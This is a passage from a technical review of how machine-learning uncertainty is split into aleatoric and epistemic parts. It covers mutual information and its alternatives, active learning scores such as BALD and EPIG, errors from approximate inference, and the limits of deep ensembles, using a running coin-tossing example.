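Wimmer and colleagues looked for the same behavior in trained networks. They used deep ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution over the weights around one trained network, and drew ten sets of weights from that distribution. They tested both methods on handwritten digits from MNIST and small color photographs in ten classes from CIFAR-10. They scaled entropy to have a maximum of 1, averaged over the test images, and repeated each experiment three times.

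First they varied the amount of training data from 1% to 100%. More training data cannot make a test photograph less ambiguous, but on CIFAR-10 the ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell from 0.71 to 0.05, while its epistemic estimate fell from 0.23 to 0.07. With 1% of the data, the split therefore attributed about three quarters of the ensemble's uncertainty to noise, much as it does for the unknown coin. Aleatoric estimates started high and fell in three of the four combinations of method and dataset. The exception was the Laplace approximation on MNIST, where the epistemic estimate was 0.77 and the aleatoric estimate 0.01 with 1% of the data.

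Next they shrank the MNIST digits to 3 × 3 pixels. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose from 0.005 to 0.53, while its epistemic estimate rose only from 0.003 to 0.012. They had expected a noticeable rise in epistemic uncertainty, because blurred classes have more complicated boundaries, and they judged the low value implausible. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment. A network trained on tens of thousands of blurred digits might estimate the label probabilities quite well, and for the gambler's coin, mutual information after n tosses is about 0.72/n bits however noisy the coin is. The disagreement between methods is harder to dismiss. On the same 3 × 3 digits, the Laplace approximation gave an epistemic estimate of 0.31, about 26 times the ensemble's, so at least one of them must be wrong.

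Tests on data with two numerical features and four overlapping classes gave similar results. As the overlap increased, the aleatoric estimate from an ensemble of small neural networks rose, while its epistemic estimate was close to zero. Both estimates rose for a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees.

In the last experiments, the models classified drawings of rectangles as taller than wide or wider than tall. As the test rectangles approached squares, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose, as it should for a borderline case, but most of the Laplace approximation's estimated uncertainty was epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty should also rise on random polygons, which were absent from training, and it did for both methods. However, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose as well, and the Laplace approximation gave about five times as much total uncertainty. Both methods used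 the same formulas throughout, so these differences come from the second-order distributions that each method produced, and a better formula alone would not remove them.

### Measures derived from other losses

Most of the proposed replacements keep the second-order distribution and change the formula. Sale and colleagues do this systematically with definitions that work for any proper scoring rule, a loss that a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting her true belief. Logarithmic loss gives entropy and mutual information, and squared error gives variance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) extends the approach to credal sets.

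*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) responds to the doubts about mutual information by replacing it with the average pairwise divergence between models. It leaves the aleatoric term unchanged.

The four beliefs about a coin have the following epistemic uncertainty under different measures. Variance here means the variance of the chance of heads, and zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one.

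| Belief about the chance of heads | Mutual information (bits) | Pairwise divergence (bits) | Variance | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over [0, 1] | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Exactly 0 or exactly 1 | 1.00 | Infinite | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Even over [0.3, 0.7] | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| Even over [0.45, 0.85] | 0.043 | 0.089 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

All four measures are higher for the trick coin than for the unknown coin, so none satisfies A2. Pairwise divergence raises the unknown coin's score considerably, but it also makes the trick coin's score infinite, and the location shift still matters.

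Shifting the range from [0.3, 0.7] to [0.45, 0.85] raises mutual information slightly, leaves variance unchanged and almost eliminates epistemic uncertainty under zero-one loss. Each result makes sense for a particular task. Someone guessing heads or tails will guess heads for nearly every coin in [0.45, 0.85], so learning the exact chance would rarely change the guess, but someone setting betting odds needs the exact chance in both cases. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) proposes matching the measure to the prediction task, and cautions that candidates can agree on the most likely class while the true distribution remains uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also treats the choice of loss as the way to adapt the measures.

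*Subjective Risk Decomposition* uses the same mathematics to argue for a stronger conclusion, that uncertainty measures need no axioms because they follow from the choice of loss and from what the user intends to deploy. If a user deploys one of five networks at random, their disagreement is uncertainty about which model will make the prediction, and it counts as epistemic. If the user deploys the average of all five, the same number becomes part of the entropy of a single predictor, which people usually call aleatoric. The decomposition also contains a third term, the gap between the average prediction and the truth, which is left out when only the aleatoric and epistemic parts are added. Nobody can compute this gap without knowing the true distribution. The choice of loss can therefore settle which formula to use, but it cannot establish that the second-order distribution is any good.

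### Variance for each label

Variance is the replacement that Sale and colleagues develop furthest. They treat a problem with K classes as K yes-or-no questions. If Θ_k is the uncertain probability of class k, the law of total variance splits each question into two parts:

Var(Y_k) = E[Θ_k(1 − Θ_k)] + Var(Θ_k)

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. Summing each over the classes gives the overall measures. These measures satisfy A5 and the versions of A3 and A4 that concern aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, in their strict forms. Only A2 fails for epistemic uncertainty, which is unavoidable. The new measures performed about as well as mutual information in out-of-distribution tests, so the gain is mainly in interpretation.

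Separate uncertainty figures for each class can be useful in themselves. In one example, a combined PET and CT scan of a cancer patient, uncertainty was low for melanoma, but both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask experts to label more scans of only those two diseases.

Toure and Stephens point out that using variance to satisfy A5 has a drawback for rare classes, because a probability with mean μ can have a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). If a dangerous disease has an average predicted probability of 1%, its variance cannot exceed about 0.01, however strongly the models disagree. Toure and Stephens instead divide the variance by twice the mean. The resulting score, Var(Θ_k)/(2μ_k), has an upper limit close to 0.5 for a rare class, and its sum over the classes approximates mutual information. The score depends on location and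 so violates A5, which they consider acceptable when rare classes matter most. The approximation is least reliable for rare classes, so they supply a skewness check that flags when to distrust it.

For numerical outcomes, *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) builds uncertainty measures from the regions where a distribution is most concentrated. These measures satisfy an adapted list of axioms, while other regression measures generally satisfy only some of them. The mean-preserving-spread property holds only in its weak form, and some spreads can lower total uncertainty.

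### Sets of distributions without weights

A credal set represents uncertainty differently, as every distribution the learner considers possible, with no weights attached. The learner therefore never has to express ignorance as an even spread. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe one way to obtain such a set, which is to start from many priors and update each with Bayes' rule. In a standard version for the coin, k heads in n tosses give predictions from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). Before any toss the interval is [0, 1]. After eight heads in ten tosses it is roughly [0.67, 0.83], and after 800 in 1,000 it is only 0.002 wide.

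The generalized Hartley measure quantifies the epistemic uncertainty in a credal set. It takes the probability that the set assigns to each group of labels without dividing it within the group, multiplies it by the logarithm of the group's size, and sums the results. For a coin, the total in bits is the width of the interval for the probability of heads. It equals 1 before any data, approaches zero as tosses accumulate, and is 0.4 for both [0.3, 0.7] and [0.45, 0.85]. According to *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025), the measure satisfies all six axioms on a list for credal measures, while the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set fails one of them.

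The aleatoric part is harder to measure because, as Shaker and Hüllermeier report, nobody had found an equally well-justified extension of Shannon entropy to credal sets. Researchers therefore take the highest entropy in the set as the total uncertainty and obtain one of the two parts by subtraction. For [0.3, 0.7] the total is 1 bit, and subtracting the Hartley measure leaves 0.6 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, although every coin in that interval has an entropy of at least 0.88. The alternative is to use the lowest entropy as the aleatoric part, which gives a lower bound on the noise if the set contains the truth. Epistemic uncertainty is then the gap between the highest and lowest entropy, which is 0.12 bits for [0.3, 0.7] and 0.39 for [0.45, 0.85]. This violates A5 much more than mutual information does.

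Credal sets also discard information. They usually include all mixtures of their members, so the belief that a coin has either two heads or two tails becomes the interval [0, 1], the same as for a coin the gambler knows nothing about. The two coins therefore tie, as A2 and weak A3 together require, even though the gambler knows more about the first. The interval's width also depends on the 2 in the formula, which is an assumption about how much weight the priors get relative to the data. If it were 10, the interval after ten tosses would be 0.5 wide instead of 0.17.

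## What quantity does mutual information actually estimate?

Wimmer and colleagues judged mutual information by the properties a measure of ignorance should have. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper by Freddie Bickford Smith, Jannik Kossen and four coauthors, instead names the quantity mutual information should match and computes how far off it is. The paper argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many things, and that mutual information is only an estimate, often a poor one, of the uncertainty that more data would remove.

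### Seven quantities under two words

In a popular reading of the literature, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues find four meanings of aleatoric uncertainty:

- the entropy a model's prediction would still have after infinite training data
- the entropy of the process that generates the training data
- the entropy of the process that generates the data used for evaluation
- the expected conditional entropy under the current posterior

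Epistemic uncertainty can mean three things: the drop in predictive entropy that infinite data would bring, the entropy of the parameters, or mutual information. Some of these are equal in special cases, but in general they differ. For example, many parameter settings of a neural network can give the same predictions, so the entropy of the parameters may be large even when there is little left to learn about the outcome.

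Their alternative distinguishes four quantities: the model's predictive uncertainty, the reducible part of that uncertainty, the model's predictive performance, and the spread of the data. Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads. Its predictive uncertainty is 0.47 bits, which depends only on the model. The spread of the data is 1 bit, which depends only on the coin. Performance depends on both, and the model's average log loss is 1.74 bits, so its low predictive uncertainty is not a sign of good performance.

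### Uncertainty as the loss of the best action

The paper starts from a decision. Someone must choose an action a before learning the outcome z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) states how costly that action is for each outcome. Given beliefs p, the best action has the lowest expected loss, and this lowest value measures the uncertainty in p:

h[p] = min over a of E_p[ℓ(a, z)]

Sale and colleagues define total uncertainty in the same way, and the idea goes back to DeGroot (1962). Variance and entropy are both special cases.

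With squared loss, the action is a single number, and

E_p[(a − z)²] = Var(z) + (a − E_p[z])²

The best choice is the mean, which makes the last term zero and leaves the variance. With log loss, the action is a whole forecast distribution a, and

E_p[−log₂ a(z)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ a)

The divergence is zero only if the forecast equals p, so the best action is to report one's beliefs. The remaining loss is the entropy. A gambler who gives heads a probability of 3/4 therefore has an uncertainty of 0.19 under squared loss and 0.81 bits under log loss.

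### What more data would remove

If a model has seen n examples and then receives m more, its uncertainty falls by h[p_n] − h[p_{n+m}], which can be negative. After eight heads in ten tosses of the unknown coin, the gambler predicts heads with probability 3/4. If the next toss lands tails, that probability drops to 9/13 and the entropy of her prediction rises from 0.81 to 0.89 bits.

Expected uncertainty reduction is the average of this difference over the datasets that the real process might produce:

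EUR(π, m) = E[h[p_n] − h[p_{n+m}]]

Here π is the policy for gathering data. Letting m go to infinity gives the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the average uncertainty remaining is the irreducible part. The definition needs a loss to fix h, a learning method to turn data into predictions, and a policy to determine which data arrive. The learning method doesn't have to be Bayesian.

An example from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows why the sampling policy matters. Every input is either 0 or 1. A single hidden fair coin flip fixes the label at input 1, while each label at input 0 is a fresh, independent flip. Before any sampling, the label at input 1 has 1 bit of uncertainty. One sample at input 1 removes that uncertainty, but a policy that samples only at input 0 never reduces it. If each sample independently has a 1% chance of falling at input 1, an average of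 0.37 bits remains after 100 samples. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) likewise treats epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce.

The policy stops mattering in the limit if the model is well specified, the updating is exact and the samples cover the input space densely. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues call these requirements very strict.

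However, because the definition holds the learning method fixed, it can count error as irreducible even when a better model would eliminate it. A linear model fitted to a curved relation, for example, absorbs the misfit into its learned noise level. The definition also relies on the model's own uncertainty. A method that grew more confident with every example, whatever the example showed, would make all uncertainty look reducible, even for a fair coin. A large reducible part is therefore not in itself evidence that more data would improve the predictions. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues hold that uncertainty alone cannot show whether a model deserves trust and that evaluation against outside data is crucial.

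### Mutual information as a guess about the future

Mutual information enters as an attempt to estimate the reducible part under log loss without waiting for the data. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose infinite data would single out one parameter setting, θ∞. The prediction would then have entropy H(p_θ∞).
2. Nobody knows θ∞ yet, but the posterior gives a probability to each candidate. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior average, E_θ[H(p_θ)], which is the expected conditional entropy.
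3. Subtracting this guess from the current total entropy, which is known, gives mutual information.

Mutual information is thus the model's estimate of how much entropy infinite data would remove. In effect, the gambler draws a coin from her current beliefs, imagines tossing it forever, records how far her entropy falls, and averages over many draws. Her estimate would be right on average if the unknown coin came from a machine that makes every bias equally often, but it can be far off for a particular coin. Before any toss, mutual information is 0.28 bits, while the true reduction is zero for a fair coin and one bit for a two-headed one.

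### An experiment with exact posteriors

To measure the error, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues used two problems simple enough for exact Bayesian inference, so none of the error came from approximate inference. One was a fair coin whose bias the model did not know. The other was a normal distribution whose mean and variance, both 1, were also unknown to the model. They trained on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and averaged the results over 50 random seeds.

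Mutual information was compared with two targets: the long-run drop in predictive entropy, and the information that the next real observation would give about the parameters, averaged over that observation's true distribution. It was closer to the second, one-step target, and its error against both targets shrank as the data grew and the predictions converged to the truth.

The gambler's coin shows how this happens. Suppose she starts with every bias equally likely and the first toss lands heads. Her mutual information is now 0.20 bits, whichever coin she is holding. The true values, in bits, are:

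| Target | Fair coin | Two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy that infinite tosses would remove | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| Average information from the next toss about the bias | 0.12 | 0.34 |

For the fair coin, the long-run reduction in predictive entropy is negative. One head has made the gambler slightly overconfident, and further tosses would raise her predictive entropy from 0.92 bits to 1. Mutual information cannot be negative, so it can never indicate such an increase.

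The one-step target is easier to estimate because the gambler knows how each possible result would change her posterior. She can be wrong only about how likely each result is, as when she gives heads a probability of 2/3 instead of the fair coin's 1/2. For the long-run target, she would need to know the bias itself. For a fair coin, the root-mean-square error over possible sequences of tosses is 0.28 bits for the long-run target and 0.07 bits for the one-step target after one toss. After ten tosses, the errors are 0.13 and 0.03 bits.

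A fair coin is a special case: no coin has higher entropy, so mutual information can only overstate the long-run reduction in uncertainty. With nearly noiseless data, mutual information understates the reduction. In the photograph experiment by Wimmer and colleagues, the ensemble's total uncertainty fell by 0.82, from 0.94 to 0.12, as the training data grew, but mutual information at the start was only 0.23. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues point out that, for this and a similar result, assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear would have been much more accurate. They add that these earlier studies did not meet the assumptions of their derivation.

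### Why the score still helps to choose training data

In the setups that Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues studied, total entropy tended to estimate the long-run reduction in uncertainty better than mutual information did. Yet in active learning, models trained on labels chosen by mutual information (the BALD score) performed better than those trained on labels chosen by total entropy.

Their explanation is that active learning has a short horizon. The learner requests one label or a small batch, updates the model and chooses again, so the relevant quantity is how much it will learn from the next label. Mutual information tracks this one-step gain more closely than the long-run gain. They do not claim that this holds in every setting.

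The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Choosing which input to label requires only a good ranking of the candidates, and the experiment measured squared error on a single coin, which doesn't test a ranking. The older account by Houlsby and colleagues also predicts the result, because selecting inputs by total entropy wastes labels on noisy ones no matter how far ahead the learner looks.

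Short-run learning about parameters can also be useless for prediction. Bickford Smith and colleagues proved this in 2023 with a model of an unknown smooth function on a line. Suppose the user needs predictions only between 0 and 1, and observes the function at the points M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the function goes to infinity, while the information gained about any value between 0 and 1 goes to zero. This is because each observation provides information about the function near that point, and none of the points is near the interval.

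Their replacement, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures what the label y of a candidate input x would reveal about the label y* of a target input x*, drawn at random from the inputs the user cares about:

EPIG(x) = E_x*[I(y; y* | x, x*)]

EPIG is also an expected reduction in uncertainty, but about the target label instead of the parameters. In a two-class problem with 100,000 unlabeled points and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than random selection over 100 repetitions because it kept choosing points at the edges of the input space. Larger pools made it worse because they contained more such points. EPIG performed well with the large pool. Its advantage was also large on handwritten digits when the task was to tell 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits. However, EPIG can require more computation in classification because it must average over target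 inputs as well as models.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* derives an exact rule for how much an observation is expected to reduce mutual information, the epistemic term, at a target. The reduction equals the information the observation gives about the unknown quantity, minus the information it would still give if the target's outcome were already known. BALD omits the subtracted term, so it can give a high score to an observation that does not reduce the epistemic term at the target, or even raises it.

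### What defenders of the split can keep

The two-way split lets a developer report an aleatoric and an epistemic figure for each prediction without knowing how anyone will use them. Dropping it would mean losing that convenience, because expected uncertainty reduction requires a stated decision and a plan for gathering data. Its infinite-data version is also usually impossible to compute. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues accept this and recommend estimating the benefit of a finite amount of data instead. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Kirchhof and colleagues take the milder position of keeping both words for rough communication, provided that researchers state exactly what they mean and which task the estimate should serve.

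*Subjective Risk Decomposition* goes further in defending the split. It includes a third term in the sum, the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues keep this outside check separate. For the fair coin after one head, the expected conditional entropy is 0.72 bits, the mutual information is 0.20 and the gap is 0.08, which add up to 1 bit.

Defenders can also treat mutual information as an estimate of regret. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplhám, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty, much as Sale and colleagues do, as expected regret, which is how much worse the current predictor should do than one that knows the true parameters. Under log loss, the true regret at an input is the divergence of the model's prediction from the true distribution. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) notes that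 the average of this regret over the posterior is exactly mutual information. Regret requires no assumptions about infinite data or how someone will collect them, and it is never negative. But mutual information is only an estimate of the true regret. After one head, the gambler's true regret is 0.08 bits if the coin is fair and 0.58 if it has two heads, while her mutual information is 0.20 in both cases.

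Another advantage of regret is that researchers can test estimates of it on inputs that many people have labeled. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen uncertainty methods on such data, using the distribution of human labels to approximate the true one. On a set of small photographs, the methods' ranking by how well they identified regret differed largely from their ranking by usefulness in active learning, and both rankings were stable across random seeds. A method's success at choosing which inputs to label is therefore weak evidence that its epistemic scores identify where its predictions fall short.

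## How does approximate inference distort the epistemic estimate?

Even an exact posterior gives only an estimate of how much could be learned from more data. Neural networks add further error because every practical approximation to the exact posterior leaves something out. The choice of approximation matters a great deal. Wimmer and colleagues found that the Laplace approximation and an ensemble gave conflicting results for the same blurred digits.

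### What each approximation leaves out

A neural network's posterior usually has many modes, which are separate regions of parameter settings that fit the data well, with worse settings in between. Jiménez and colleagues note that the Laplace approximation and variational inference often capture only one mode. The Laplace approximation does so by design, since it starts from a single trained network. Variational inference adjusts a distribution from a simple family to match the posterior. The usual measure of fit heavily penalizes putting weight where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalizes missing a whole mode. If two modes give different predictions for an input, a method that covers only one of them leaves that disagreement out of its epistemic estimate.

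Many variational methods are also "mean-field", meaning they treat the weights as independent. Suppose the true posterior for two weights is normal, with a variance of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The epistemic variance is then 0.38 instead of 3.8 for a prediction that depends on the sum of the weights, and 0.38 instead of 0.2 for one that depends on their difference. The same approximation can therefore be overconfident at one input and underconfident at another.

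With Monte Carlo dropout, the spread depends on a rate that the user sets. Take a prediction that adds up contributions c_i from the units of a hidden layer. If dropout switches off each unit with probability r, and scales up the rest to keep the average unchanged, the variance of the prediction is

r/(1 − r) · Σ c_i²

This formula does not include the number of training examples, so data can affect the spread only by changing the contributions. Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 quadruples the variance if the contributions stay the same.

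Deep ensembles can reach several modes because their members start from different random weights, but all the members see the same dataset. For a predicted mean f that depends on the dataset D and the random seed s, the law of total variance gives

Var(f) = E_D[Var_s(f | D)] + Var_D(E_s[f | D])

The first term is procedural uncertainty and the second is data uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues point out that a deep ensemble measures only the procedural part, even with infinitely many members.

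Ensembles that use less compute also lose some of the procedural part. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that shared the early part of their training and then continued separately. According to their fitted curve, sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the disagreement between fully independent runs. In their tests, LoRA ensembles, which train small add-on matrices on top of one shared network, showed only a quarter to a half as much disagreement as full copies that split off at the same point.

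### Comparing an ensemble with 200 networks

Jiménez and colleagues measured how much variance the approximations miss by using an artificial regression problem from which they could draw as many datasets as they liked. The true curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where noise is low, and is smooth on the right, where noise is higher. They drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. They call these 200 networks the reference distribution, and the variance across them includes both data and procedural uncertainty.

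They compared it with the epistemic variance that each method estimated from a single dataset. One of the methods was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws parameter settings by simulating a path through the posterior and is exact if run for long enough. The averages over the test inputs were:

| Method | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
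| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

The ten-member deep ensemble underestimated the reference variance by about 83% with 100 examples and 69% with 500. A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a different random sample of the dataset, which should add some data uncertainty, but it underestimated the variance even more (85% and 77%). The dropout estimate hardly changed between the two sample sizes, while the reference variance fell by two thirds.

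The data uncertainty missing from the ensemble's estimate can't fully explain its shortfall, although Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to it. In their breakdown of the reference distribution, procedural uncertainty exceeded data uncertainty at almost every input. If that was also true on average with 100 examples, the procedural part alone was above 0.02, about three times the ensemble's estimate. Differences in training may have contributed, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data, while the settings listed for the ensemble include 50, 250 and 500 passes.

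The ensemble did better on real data. Jiménez and colleagues split 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict trip duration. The variance across these 500 networks was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. The estimate from a deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips was 0.0083, which is 36% below the total but only 14% below the procedural part. The bootstrap ensemble's estimate was 0.0082.

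Jain and Bates found similar proportions in classification. They divided a bootstrap estimate of mutual information into a part from resampling the data and a part from changing the seed. Across four tasks, two with everyday photographs, one with skin lesions and one with news articles, the resampling part was typically 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed part. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered 83% to 94% of the seed part. These ratios imply that it captured roughly 54% to 78% of the bootstrap total. The taxi ensemble's 64% falls in this range, which suggests that the artificial curve was an unusually hard case.

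### What a few members can express

For classification, the number of members limits the entropy-based estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with N members and C classes, this estimate cannot exceed log N or log C, whichever is smaller. The estimate equals the information that the label gives about which member made the prediction, and identifying one of N members takes at most log N. With five members, the estimate can therefore reach at most 2.3 bits on a problem with 1,000 classes, where the theoretical maximum is about 10 bits.

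Small ensembles also underestimate epistemic uncertainty on average. For the trick coin, the true mutual information is 1 bit. Suppose each ensemble member is a random draw from the gambler's belief, so it is certain of either heads or tails. Two members agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and disagree half the time, which gives 1 bit, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. The average rises to 0.83 bits with five members and 0.92 bits with ten. In general, the average shortfall is the expected KL divergence of the ensemble's averaged prediction from the average over infinitely many members.

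A further limit is that some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cannot occur at all. Consider two members and two classes. Suppose one member is certain of the first class and the other gives the second class a probability of s. If h(s) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s, then

aleatoric = ½ h(s)

total = h(s/2)

epistemic = h(s/2) − ½ h(s)

As s rises from 0 to 1, the members go from complete agreement to complete contradiction. The values in bits are:

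| s | Aleatoric | Total | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Christensen and colleagues prove that no other pair of predictions has the same total uncertainty with less aleatoric uncertainty. The curve is therefore the boundary of the estimates that two members can produce. If the aleatoric estimate is 0.23 bits, the epistemic estimate must be either at most 0.05 bits or at least 0.76 bits, because the predictions of two members this confident must be either nearly the same or nearly opposite. A larger ensemble could give a value in between, for example if one confident member out of ten made a different prediction from the rest.

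This gap closes when aleatoric uncertainty reaches 0.5 bits. For an ensemble of N members, Christensen and colleagues show that the boundary extends no further than log(2)/N, or 1/N bits, which is 0.1 bits for ten members. Below that level, the two estimates cannot vary independently. The proof that this is the true boundary covers only two classes, and the general case is a conjecture supported by simulations.

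The boundary matters most for confident predictions. For two classes, it implies the following upper limits on the epistemic share of total uncertainty:

| Averaged probability of the likelier class | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18% | 43% | 65% |
| 99.5% | 11% | 26% | 37% |
| 99.95% | 8% | 19% | 27% |

As a network becomes more confident, the largest share that an ensemble can classify as epistemic falls, whatever the network actually knows.

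### Epistemic collapse

Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, and their ensembles tend to have lower estimated epistemic uncertainty even when data are limited, an effect called epistemic collapse. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, documented it by varying the width of simple networks and the amount of training data, using ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout. They had expected epistemic uncertainty to rise with width, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways.

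On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell with more training data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks with little training data, where Fellaji and Pennerath expected it to peak. They call this region "the hole". Similarly, the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble of ten convolutional networks rose until the training set reached about 1,000 images, before it began to fall.

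The result on MNIST might be harmless, since wider networks were also more accurate and may have had less left to learn. This doesn't explain the hole, because a network trained on very few photographs has a lot to learn. In this region, the epistemic estimate was even lower for pictures of house numbers, which were absent from training, than for ordinary test photographs.

Christensen and colleagues tested convolutional networks with 4 to 41 million parameters on the same two datasets. Both estimates fell as the networks grew, but the epistemic one fell faster, to about 20% of the total in the largest networks. They consider the boundary one of several causes of this.

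Another possible cause, which they credit to Andreas Kirsch, is implicit ensembling. A large network may act like a collection of smaller networks whose outputs it averages internally. If the smaller networks vary independently, averaging M of them divides the variance by M, so large networks agree with each other more than small ones do. In the trick coin example, suppose small networks are equally likely to be certain of heads or tails, and each large network averages five of them. Total uncertainty across many large networks is still 1 bit, but now 0.83 bits count as aleatoric and only 0.17 as epistemic.

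Kirsch tested the idea with ensembles of ensembles, measuring the disagreement among ten groups of networks as the groups grew, and with single networks of increasing width. The results are consistent with the hypothesis. But larger groups disagree less almost by construction, so the evidence that single networks average internally comes from the width tests, and changing the width also changes other things.

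Collapse can also occur without large networks. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) examines networks that make predictions about molecules, roads and other linked data by passing information between neighboring points. Independently trained networks made very similar predictions. In classification, an ensemble of five gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with about 20% in well-known image benchmarks. In traffic-speed prediction, the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, and its forecasts scored worse than one fixed distribution used for every road. Vieira and colleagues link the collapse to message passing, which smooths differences between neighbors and so limits how much the networks can disagree.

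For ensembles of language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the average member's avoidable loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor, into disagreement among members and the avoidable loss that remains after combining them. The remainder includes errors that all members share, which don't show up as disagreement and may be counted as noise in the usual split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In their fits, making a model ten times larger reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, but reduces the remainder by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore makes up a growing share of the avoidable loss as models get larger.

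This is compatible with the 20% figure because Christensen and colleagues divide by total uncertainty, which includes noise. Epistemic uncertainty can become a smaller part of that total while capturing a larger share of the error that a better model would avoid. The language-model result depends on an estimate of the perfect predictor's loss, which nobody knows exactly, and with some estimates that share grows only slowly. The result also comes from models trained on large amounts of text, so it is weak evidence about the hole that Fellaji and Pennerath found with small datasets.

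### How much the remedies recover

Adding ensemble members raises the cap, reduces the bias and shrinks the region of impossible values. In experiments by Christensen and colleagues, the epistemic share increased with the number of members. But the average epistemic estimate was mostly flat after they corrected for bias, which means that much of the apparent increase came from measuring the same disagreement more accurately. More members cannot help if every training run leads to nearly the same predictions. When Vieira and colleagues increased the ensemble from five members to ten, their results hardly changed.

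The bias correction that Christensen and colleagues use is the jackknife. It recomputes the estimate with each member left out in turn, then extrapolates to an infinitely large ensemble:

corrected estimate = N × (estimate from all N members) − (N − 1) × (average estimate with one left out)

The correction requires no further training. With five members and the trick coin, it raises the average estimate from 0.83 to 1.04 bits, close to the true value of 1. With two members the average is exactly 1, but each result is either 0 or 2 bits, and 2 bits is impossible for a coin. The correction is therefore better for comparing averages across ensemble sizes than for judging one input. It also can't overcome the cap when there are fewer members than classes.

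Forcing ensemble members to disagree doesn't work either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized similar predictions during training, and disagreement rose at every model size. But the individual members became less accurate, which largely canceled the benefit of combining them.

Bootstrapping addresses the missing data uncertainty and has the best theoretical support. Jain and Bates prove that, under assumptions that include a correctly specified and identifiable model, the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the exact mutual information approaches 1 as data accumulate. This guarantee is for large datasets, but epistemic uncertainty matters most in small ones. Jain and Bates give the training examples random weights, so every ensemble member learns from all of them. Jiménez and colleagues instead trained each bootstrap member on a sample only 60% as large as the dataset, which may be one reason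 their bootstrap did no better than an ordinary ensemble. Resampling can't reveal a feature of the true curve that is absent from the original dataset.

Richer posterior approximations such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo should in principle recover the missing modes and correlations, but in the artificial regression problem with 100 examples, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave about 52 times the reference variance. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the curve. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Bayesian methods, because a posterior also reflects its prior and need not match the variation among trained networks. But on the taxi data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also exceeded the reference variance, by a factor of about nine, while the much cruder Laplace approximation came within 6% of it.

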